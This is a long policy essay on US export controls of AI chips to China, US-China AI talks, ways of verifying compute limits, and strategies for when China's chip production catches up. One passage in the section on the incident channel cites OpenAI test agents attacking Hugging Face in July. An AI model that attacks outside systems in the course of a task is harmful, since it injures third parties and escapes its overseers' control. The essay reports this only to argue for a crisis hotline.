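Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026). David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI, argued in 2025 that selling China weaker chips would deny Huawei a huge home market in which to grow before competing abroad.

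Much of their case depends on software. Most engineers build AI programs on CUDA, a set of tools that works only with Nvidia's chips, so moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retuning the code. Few companies will go to that trouble while they can buy Nvidia's chips, so Huawei earns less and hears from fewer users about faults in its products.

However, Nvidia can take customers from Huawei only if Huawei has chips left to sell, and there is little sign that it did in 2026. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan (about 900,000 dollars) on the unofficial market, roughly three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker chip that needs no special permission from Washington. Buyers this short of chips would have used most of the H200s in addition to Huawei's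 chips, so sales would have increased Chinese compute without taking much business from Huawei. Sacks' argument will become stronger when Huawei can fill all its orders, but by then Huawei will also have had years of practice making chips.

Chinese officials also want to limit the harm from depending on American chips, so they want companies to use Chinese chips for inference, which means running finished models for users, and to save the H200s for training. Porting a finished model to a new chip is easier than training one on it, and the growing number of users gives Huawei a large and steady market for inference chips. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that a free software project now lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several of Huawei's systems. One Chinese analyst told the paper that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already do many of the inference jobs that companies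 had planned to give the H200. Bresnick calls this a "portfolio approach", in which China buys American chips while it funds the development of Chinese replacements.

Sacks himself acknowledged in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. Chinese companies may well depend on Nvidia, as the prices suggest, but the Chinese government decides how many chips get in, and it has limited them to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. But it may let in more when the shortage becomes severe enough, as the August deliveries suggest.

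#### How fast a cut-off would hurt

China's dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if Washington can threaten to cut off the supply and China can't quickly replace it. Washington can act fast, as it did with the H20 ban, which took effect almost overnight. But unlike gas, chips that China has already bought would keep working for years after a cutoff.

Suppose Chinese companies own a million H200s and buy 500,000 more each year. On the day Washington stops sales, they lose nothing. A year later they have a million instead of 1.5 million, a third fewer. If Chinese factories can replace half the missing deliveries, the shortfall is only a sixth. American officials would have to wait a year for a modest effect, and buyers who saw the ban coming could have stockpiled.

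Companies that rent chips abroad can lose access to all of them in a day. When the Commerce Department issued the November rule against remote access, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. If Washington wants China to depend on American computing power, it should prefer renting chips to selling them, as in Rhodium Group's transactional scenario, where American cloud companies serve Chinese demand. But Chinese labs could use the rented chips to train models that narrow the American lead, and they would keep those models after a cut-off.

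Washington has now carried out much of this threat, but it can still bargain by offering to ease the restrictions. For instance, it could approve some of the licences that operators serving Chinese companies now need, in return for concessions from Beijing. The approvals could come with conditions and an expiry date, which a delivered chip does not have.

Permission to buy a particular chip loses value over time. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, and another Chinese analyst quoted by Global Times says that Chinese chips are closing the gap with it. If Washington wants to trade this concession for something, it should do so before Chinese-made chips make it worthless. Washington got little for allowing H20 sales and, apart from tariff revenue, no visible return for allowing H200 sales.

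### The incident channel and the AI dialogue

The other kind of bargain starts from a shared danger. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI, which would be the first since Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent pressed for an emergency channel when he met Chinese officials just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and both governments then announced it.

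The US and Chinese statements agree on the substance but use different terms. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the same two results but kept the term "artificial intelligence". The White House had said that both countries would use Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

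Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If the OpenAI test agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into Chinese power stations instead, Chinese officers might have taken it for an attack by the American military. American officials could have quickly called to explain that a company's test agents were responsible, but only if OpenAI had noticed the break-in and told them.

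Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments have not said which incidents justify a hotline call or what each would have to disclose. Either side could also decline a call, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart tried to reach him after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

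Neither president had promised to slow AI development. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi talked of keeping AI under human control. The agreement lets each government ask the other questions but doesn't limit either country's labs, so the American lead has not yet produced anything resembling Amodei's plan.

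### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua reported nothing about chips, the incident channel or whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place.

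Bessent described the most specific result of the talks. He told CNBC the next day that both presidents wanted humans "always" involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

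Even if Beijing accepts Bessent's wording, it rules out little. A commander who approves a list of 200 targets that software picked is "involved", and Bessent didn't say where a "major" operation begins. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that officers under pressure may come to rely on AI's advice unless the rules define which decisions people must make. The 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden was narrower and clearer. Both governments put in writing that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

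Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. At the same summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The main obstacle on the American side to a deal in which both countries accept limits is therefore the president's unwillingness to offer any.

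### Who gains by waiting

A government that expects to be stronger later has a reason to put off a deal. How strong that reason is depends on what the deal would fix in place. Suppose the two countries agreed to keep their present shares of compute. If *R* is the compute gap, China's share of the combined total is

share = 1 / (1 + *R*).

By Rhodium Group's figures, China's share is about 14 per cent now and would rise to 17 or 25 per cent by 2030 if Washington takes the transactional path, so Beijing would do better to wait in either case. Under strict enforcement of the controls, China's share in 2030 would be 17 per cent if its chip production expands and 6 per cent if it doesn't. Waiting would then be better for Beijing only if Chinese leaders were almost 80 per cent sure that production would expand.

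Strict controls therefore give Beijing more reason to settle early. In 2027, China would be negotiating with a share of only 8 per cent. After that, American leverage would last only if Chinese production fell short of expectations. The calculation leaves out a lot, including how Beijing rates its own factories and how soon it expects AI to matter most. If Beijing expected the decisive systems to arrive in 2028, waiting until 2030 for a better share would be too late.

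A limit on how powerful models may become would bind American labs first, because they would reach it first, and Chinese labs could keep improving until they caught up. China therefore has good reason to accept such a limit early, while the United States would give up the most. Washington would be offering its lead as a concession rather than using it as a threat, and it has less to offer as the lead shrinks. But officials who are far ahead also see the least need to give anything up, so a president may be hardest to persuade when Washington has the most to offer.

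### Why each side would doubt the other's promise

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that countries can fail to reach a deal that both would prefer, because neither can trust the other to keep it once circumstances change. The United States and China both face this problem in negotiating an AI agreement.

China would worry that the United States could restart the race and win it before anyone reacted. If a forbidden training run took the leading American developer two months, a Chinese developer with a sixth of the compute would need a year for it. Inspectors visiting every six months would catch the Chinese run halfway through but could miss the American run entirely. Beijing would therefore want closer supervision of American data centres than of its own, or more chips, so that it could catch up if the deal collapsed.

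The United States would worry that by the time China reaches the limit, it will make enough of its own chips that cutting off supply would no longer punish a breach. Washington could reduce this risk by granting access in stages, for example through licences to rent chips that come up for renewal every year and lapse if inspections fail. Unlike a single large sale, annual licences would leave Washington something to withhold, but only while China still needs foreign chips.

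American promises also have a poor record of lasting. Washington banned the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, and it issued its remote-access rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. There, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so Chinese negotiators have to consider what the next president will do. A law would bind more firmly than a personal understanding, because Congress and the president would usually have to agree to repeal it. The pacing law that Amodei wants for domestic reasons could also give Beijing this firmer commitment.

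### How anyone could check a limit

Satellites can find most large data centres, because a site that draws a gigawatt needs large substations and cooling plants. But they can't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would regularly store a digital fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. Inspectors would later examine a sample of the chips, and the developer would have to hand over training records that explain the fingerprints. Inspectors could rerun small parts of the training to verify the records.

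The sample can be surprisingly small. If a developer uses a fraction *f* of its chips for secret training and inspectors pick *n* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of the guilty chips is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a developer secretly used one chip in a hundred, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of discovering it, whether the developer owned 100,000 chips or several million. Engineers would still have to build the recording into the chips and protect it against tampering, and companies would have to trust that inspectors weren't stealing their methods. American labs have been reluctant to give even American evaluators full access.

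Sampling also works only on chips that inspectors know about. China may hold enough smuggled chips for a very large training run, and their owners have strong reasons to hide them. The controls give Washington leverage, but they also encourage secrecy, which makes a Chinese promise hard to check. An agreement would probably need to offer amnesty to owners who declare their smuggled chips. Chips sold openly are easier to count, an advantage of licensed sales that Nvidia's defenders could emphasize more.

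A fixed limit on compute would also weaken as algorithms improve. At the present rate of improvement, negotiators would have to cut the limit by about two-thirds a year to hold AI capabilities constant, and they would have to negotiate each cut separately unless they had agreed on a schedule in advance.

Some promises need much less checking, such as an agreement by both governments to stop companies from publishing the weights of models above a certain level of hacking skill. Anyone could see a breach, and testers could download the model to measure its skill. China has its own reason to agree, since criminals threaten Chinese hospitals as well as American ones, and the Chinese lab Moonshot already says it held back its latest open model's cyber abilities. But Chinese companies win users abroad by releasing free models, so Washington would probably have to offer something in return, perhaps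 early warning of the software flaws that American models find.

### Whether the controls bring Beijing to the table

Americans who favour pressure think that China will negotiate seriously only when it is short of chips. Chinese commentators tend to think that Washington negotiates when China is strong. In July they argued that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, after China had signed AI partnerships with 28 countries (Asia Times, 2026). They also expected more restrictions to speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) were more hopeful after the May summit, calling the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising".

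Past talks give some support to the view that controls get in the way. The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no agreement, and Chinese delegates used them to protest against American technology restrictions. No second round followed under Biden. In July 2024, Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan, which shows that it will suspend safety talks to punish Washington over other issues.

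The events of November 2026 are a better test because the pressure and the talks came in the same week. On 16 November Washington issued the strictest chip rule of Trump's second term. The next day China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed the rule and threatened countermeasures. Two days later Xi met Trump anyway and called for more cooperation on AI safety. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, described the rule as a new source of friction that the two sides had to manage, and did not call for an end to the talks.

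Strict controls evidently don't stop Beijing from talking about AI safety, at least when the talks don't require it to give anything up. There is no comparable evidence that controls have won a concession. Neither government has publicly proposed that China limit its labs in exchange for chips. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and promised tighter chip restrictions in the same interview.

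Keeping safety talks separate from chip controls lets Beijing take part without accepting the controls as legitimate, and lets Washington take part without offering to ease them. But it also means that the lead isn't yet getting the United States any safety concessions from China. To get them, Washington would have to say which controls it would ease and what it wanted in return, and the two governments already disagree about broader language. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that after the May summit Washington publicized deals while Beijing publicized a doctrine. A Chinese official could easily read a promise of "strategic stability" as a promise not to tighten the chip rules, while an American official could see no connection.

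The United States will soon have a chance to link the two. Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami in December at the G20 summit of large economies. The trade truce runs out on 10 January, and the deadline for licences under the remote-access rule follows five weeks later. Beijing could use the same dates to retaliate, and its commerce ministry has not said what countermeasures it would take.

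## The missing plan for the end of the window

American negotiators can sensibly trade away a chip control only if they know what it is for and how long it will keep working. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser when the broad controls began, wrote in *The Tech High Ground* (2026) that Washington "needs a clear definition of success" if it wants to prevail over China. Critics of the controls go further and say the government has no public plan for when Chinese firms can make or buy all the chips they need.

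Officials have explained the controls often enough to make that charge testable. A plan would have to settle what Washington wants to achieve, how it will measure progress, how it will use the time, and what it will do once China catches up.

### What officials have said the controls are for

Washington used to have a measurable goal. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips. Export policy had long followed a similar rule.

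Sullivan abandoned what he called the "sliding scale" approach in September 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that in advanced chips the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". No one can say when Washington has met that goal, and officials can't use it to decide whether a larger lead is worth, for example, losing Dutch goodwill. Sullivan was clearer about how to use the time. His four pillars were funding science and new industries, attracting skilled people, protecting American technology, and working with allies, and they cover most of what people still propose in 2026.

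He also praised the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced its army to use chips from dishwashers. He argued that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and weaken its forces over time. Weakening an army and staying ahead in technology are different aims, and a control could achieve one without the other.

BIS cited China's military modernisation and human rights abuses to justify the October 2022 rule. The rule set fixed technical limits. For processors, it restricted American help to Chinese fabs working at 14 or 16 nanometres or below. TSMC's best mass-produced chips were then about three generations ahead of that limit, and by 2026 they were about five generations ahead. A fixed limit therefore produces a growing lead, as long as Chinese fabs don't get past it.

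In 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, two generations past the limit that the export controls were meant to enforce. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo calling this "disturbing". The gap looks less alarming by the commission's old measure, which counts chip generations. In 2026 SMIC still makes 7-nanometre chips while TSMC makes 2-nanometre ones, a gap of three generations, or two if SMIC's 5-nanometre pilot line reaches volume production. Counting generations gives a definite answer, but it ignores how many chips a fab can make, which is China's larger weakness.

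Officials have come closest to naming a period in two remarks. In October 2022 Sullivan called the 2020s a "decisive decade" for competition with China, according to Responsible Statecraft's *‘The stakes could not be higher’* (2022). Raimondo spoke of "a grand vision", adding, "five or six years . . . we will have achieved a lot of that". CSIS takes this as the time frame for limiting China's access to chips, but the quotation omits some words, and "that" could equally refer to rebuilding American chipmaking. Five or six years from late 2023 is 2028 or 2029, probably some years before Chinese production could match American supply.

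President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 set three goals: to lead the world in safe AI, to use AI for national security, and to build a stable international framework for it. Biden also ordered an economic assessment of the American lead over competitors, its sources and the risks to it. The assessment was due in April 2025, three months after he left office, and no result is publicly known. Besides delaying Chinese AI, BIS's rules of December 2024 had the more specific aim of "impairing [China's] development of an indigenous semiconductor industry", as Squire Patton Boggs summarises it. If the controls did that, they would lengthen the window as well as widen the gap.

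*Winning the Race*, President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, lists more than 90 measures but does not define what winning would mean. Its opening does suggest that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The plan directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how fast American and rival forces adopt AI, and to collect intelligence on leading foreign AI projects. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at "only six to nine months", according to 80,000 Hours, and concluded that "every month counts". By that reasoning, the United States would never have a large enough lead to give any of it up.

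In the November 2026 rule, BIS aims to stop foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten national security and gives advanced weapons, cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and disinformation as examples. Neither the rule's summary nor its statement of purpose contains a date or a measure of progress.

| Statement | End sought | Measure of progress | Use of the time | When China catches up |
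|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan's speech, September 2022 | The largest possible lead in key technologies | None | Science and industry, talent, protection, allies | Nothing |
| BIS rule, October 2022 | Keep advanced chips from China's military and surveillance agencies | Fixed limits on chips and fabs | Nothing | Nothing |
| Raimondo, around 2023 | Limit China's access to the best chips and tools | None, but "five or six years" | Nothing | Nothing |
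| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Lead in safe AI and use it for security | An assessment due in April 2025 | Talent, power supply, model testing, adoption by agencies | Nothing in the public text |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Win the race | Intelligence comparisons with rivals | Faster innovation, infrastructure, exports | Nothing |
| BIS rule, November 2026 | Deny rivals compute that threatens security | None in its statement of purpose | Nothing | Nothing |

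The charge is therefore too broad, because the U.S. government has published plenty about what to do with the time, and two administrations ordered officials to measure the lead. But none of these officials said publicly what the United States would do once the lead was gone.

That does not prove that no plan exists. Biden's memorandum has a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI, and most of the comparisons that the Action Plan ordered will also be secret. Any contingency plan for Chinese parity would probably be classified too. An official may also have answered the question, without attracting much notice, somewhere in the large remaining public record of hearings, commission reports and licensing guidance. But companies, allies and Congress cannot use a plan they have never seen to decide what to build or vote for.

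Sullivan's answer in 2026 is that the question rests on a mistake. "This contest has no end date," he writes, and he expects the work to take decades. He told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to avoid conflict, and he thinks this approach could survive even very powerful AI. He may be right about the contest, but the chip controls will stop working when Chinese firms can replace what the controls withhold, and officials still need to decide what policy should follow them.

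### Why nobody has published one

Officials may be vague on purpose. If the United States published an end date, Chinese fabs would know how long they had to hold out, and allied companies would know how long to wait before lobbying to regain their Chinese sales. Openly stating that the aim is to hold China back would also make talks with Beijing harder. These are good reasons to keep dates secret, but weaker ones to keep the goal secret. The Federal Reserve publishes its inflation target without announcing its next interest rate decision in advance. Secrecy also doesn't explain why officials contradict each other in public. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology, while BIS was describing the same technology as a threat in Chinese hands.

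No single department could write such a plan either. Commerce issues the rules, but State, Defense and Energy also review licence applications, and other departments control visas, military purchases and trade talks. In an unusual disclosure in November, the Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule and directed its release. Rhodium Group describes the weeks around the release as a time of "intelligence leaks, scandal, and power struggle".

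Only the president can settle disputes among departments. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, claims that Trump "invents China policy daily out of his hip pocket" and that Biden "probably had to be reminded once a month" what his China policy was.

Each new president has also changed the method. The Congressional Research Service reports that the first Trump administration mostly restricted named companies, Biden's restricted whole classes of technology, and the second Trump administration both tightened and loosened the rules in its first nine months. Trump's officials dropped Biden's Diffusion Rule, and BIS then took eighteen months to replace it, according to National Law Review. At least two presidents would have had to follow the same policy for Raimondo's five or six years.

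Disagreement about AI is probably the main reason policymakers have not planned for the end of the window. People who expect a short lead to become permanent see no need for a plan, and neither do people who want to drop the controls because they think the controls mainly help Huawei. A president who listens to both camps can put off planning, and the contradictions then show up in policy. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, write that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" for China.

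### How the window could end

Analysts have described several arrangements that could follow the present controls, and each depends on conditions that Washington could start working towards now.

#### Moving the controls to the next bottleneck

Washington could keep shifting the controls to whatever China cannot yet make. It has done this since 2022, moving from chips to older lithography machines, then to high-bandwidth memory and rented computing power. The Action Plan proposed controls on the components of chipmaking machines, and Washington and its allies still leave many of those components unrestricted.

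Moving controls from one bottleneck to the next works only if there is always another one, held by a few allied firms, and if governments agree to control it before the previous one fails. Bottlenecks can weaken quickly. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, and within two years CXMT was making some of its own, at low yields. The EUV bottleneck should last much longer, probably into the late 2030s. After a few more rounds, the whole policy would depend on EUV machines and their parts, and nobody has named a bottleneck that would come after them.

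If China made enough chips, the remaining American advantages would be model weights, data and research methods, which a thief can copy far more easily than a lithography machine. BIS's November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's control on the weights of advanced models, as Holland & Knight notes. Companies still guard their weights for their own reasons, but a government that expected to need this control later might have kept it. Controlling one bottleneck after another could extend the window by years, but Washington would still need a plan for when it closes.

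#### A lead that no longer needs controls

Washington would lose little by dropping the controls if American firms would stay ahead without them. The best argument that they would is that they have more revenue to spend on chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. That gap is wider than the 6.5-fold gap between the two countries' stocks of compute.

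However, Beijing can pay for what its companies can't afford. Sullivan describes a government that directs state banks, subsidies and procurement towards the same goal and tolerates a lot of waste. He adds that Americans used to assume their technological lead was durable, "perhaps even self-sustaining", and that events have not borne this out.

The current lead also depends heavily on the controls. The Institute for Progress estimates that sales of Nvidia's B30A alone would cut the American advantage in new chips from 31-fold to less than 4-fold. Officials could test whether this dependence is changing by easing a control on one older product and tracking how the advantage changes. The H200 might have been such a test if Beijing had let the chips in.

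#### Parity and the threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to live with parity in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a great power to act against any rival building an AI that could dominate it. It would first spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, perhaps by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Each side knows the other can do this, so neither tries to gain dominance. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the world fairly well.

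They would make it more stable by having governments explain in advance how they would escalate, building large data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see enough of each other's projects to avoid false alarms. They would combine it with more chipmaking at home and controls that keep chips and model weights away from terrorists and rogue states. On this view, chip controls would still be useful after China caught up, because both great powers would want to keep the technology from others.

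The argument needs several premises:

1. Each side can find the other's most advanced projects.
2. It can tell when a project is about to become dangerous, early enough to act.
3. It can do enough damage to stop the project for a long time.
4. The other side expects all this and holds back.
5. An attack on a data centre does not start a wider war.

The second premise looks weakest. AI progress increasingly comes from better algorithms, which a rival cannot photograph from orbit as it can a building, and labs already keep their strongest models in-house for months. Each government would have to judge a threshold that researchers inside the labs cannot agree on.

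The Stuxnet computer worm is a partial precedent for the third premise. Stuxnet, usually attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran soon replaced them, so the sabotage bought time, much as export controls do. AI projects can also spread their work over many sites. If a developer could continue at any one of five data centres, and each attack independently had an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of stopping the project would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

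A simple calculation shows how reliable the threat has to be. Let *q* be the chance that the rival stops the project in time, *G* what a state gains if it gets through, and *L* what it loses if it is stopped. Holding back is the better choice when

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50 per cent chance of being stopped is enough to deter. If the gain is ten times the loss, the chance has to exceed 91 per cent. The more decisive a government believes AI will be, the more reliable sabotage must be to deter it. This is awkward for the proposal, because the people who most want a deterrent are those who think AI will be decisive.

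Nuclear deterrence also works differently, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate and can wait until it is sure that an attack has happened, whereas under the proposal a state has to strike first, on the basis of a forecast. Researchers at RAND raised a version of this objection soon after the paper appeared. A large American lead could make matters worse, because Beijing would have the most reason to sabotage American data centres when the gap was widest. On Rhodium's figures for strict enforcement, the gap would be 12-fold in 2027.

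The proposal is still useful for planning because it doesn't depend on who has more chips. China can probably threaten American data centres today with a sixth of the compute, and the United States could threaten Chinese ones after losing its lead. Neither government has publicly adopted the idea. Stronger defences for data centres would be worth having in any case, although under the proposal both sides would leave them vulnerable to sabotage.

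#### Negotiated limits

The two governments could instead agree on limits that bind both. But, as Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Amodei's version of pacing depends on China staying behind, so it could only be temporary. A lasting agreement would probably have to set the same ceiling for both countries and let China reach it.

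Salib thinks Washington must be ready to sharply restrict trade with China to get a mutual deal. That would give Washington leverage that outlasts the chip controls, because China will still want foreign customers when it no longer needs foreign chips. But Beijing has leverage of its own, as its 2025 restrictions on rare earths showed, and cutting trade would hurt American consumers and companies too.

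The Trump administration does not want this outcome. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council in September that governments should avoid new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. A later president could disagree, but would have a smaller lead to bargain with.

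The December article in ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate its own AI companies without an agreement with China and probably keep its lead, since Chinese labs would slow down too. That makes an agreement less urgent while American labs are ahead. The argument no longer applies after parity, when neither side would be following the other.

### What a usable plan would contain

A plan would have to rank the aims of the controls, since they conflict. Washington has said it wants to slow China's military AI, hold back its chip industry, keep the world using American technology and collect money from chip sales. The H200 policy advanced the last two aims and set back the first two, but without a published ranking, no one could judge whether that was a mistake or a success.

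Sullivan's phrase for the Biden approach, "small yard, high fence", means strict controls on a few sensitive technologies. To choose which industries deserve support, he borrows criteria from Chris Miller: a clear link to national security, a tendency towards monopoly, difficulty of rebuilding in a crisis, and large benefits to neighbouring industries. Officials could adapt these criteria to decide which products to control, and also consider whether China can already make them.

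The government would also have to measure what the controls achieve. CSIS calls the idea that the United States and its allies can significantly slow China's chip industry "a hypothesis—nothing more", and asks for constant reassessment and better analysis inside government. Most public figures on the compute gap now come from think tanks with a position on the controls or companies with a product to sell. Since 2000 the Pentagon has sent Congress an annual report on China's military power, in public and classified versions. The government could report on compute, chip production and models in the same way, and keeping the sensitive details in the classified version would address much of the worry about giving secrets away.

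BIS's regulations already include a procedure for deciding when a control has stopped working. In a foreign availability determination, officials assess whether buyers can get a comparable product elsewhere in quantities that make the control ineffective. If so, BIS can lift the control, unless the president keeps it for security reasons. In 2015 BIS used this procedure to lift a control on one type of etching machine, after finding that a Chinese company could supply it. In 2022 it restricted advanced etching machines again. The case shows that Washington can lift a control, but also that officials can miss what a product is used for if they test only for availability.

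A plan could attach decisions of this kind to published measures. The triggers below are invented, and officials would have to set their own.

| Measure | Level in late 2026 | Possible trigger | Decision to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute gap between the countries | About 6.5-fold | Below 3-fold | Seek equal limits while there is still a lead to offer |
| Model gap | 6 to 12 months | Below 3 months | Shorten any waiting periods that bind only American labs, or seek Chinese ones |
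| Chinese-made immersion DUV machines | About five planned for the year | 100 good machines a year | Review whether a ban on foreign sales still achieves anything |
| Usable Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 output | Enough for all the AI processors SMIC can make | Review the memory controls and look for the next bottleneck |

Beijing could try to manipulate the triggers. Chinese officials would have a reason to exaggerate their output if Washington promised to lift a ban once China made a hundred machines a year, and to hide it if Washington promised to tighten a control at that point. Publishing the metrics but keeping the exact thresholds in the classified version would reduce the problem, though it would also make the thresholds easier for an administration to ignore.

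In November 2025 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended merging the offices that run export controls and sanctions into one body. That would end some of the disputes between departments, but the new body would still not control visas, factories or military budgets. A plan for the end of the window would need someone in the White House with authority over all of them, and a law requiring the next president to report on it as well.

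Congress could easily start by ordering the annual report in the defence bill that is due to carry the chip measures, just as the defence bill for 2000 ordered one on China's armed forces. Members would get the same indicators every year, whoever was president, and could ask officials at a public hearing what they intend to do when the numbers worsen.
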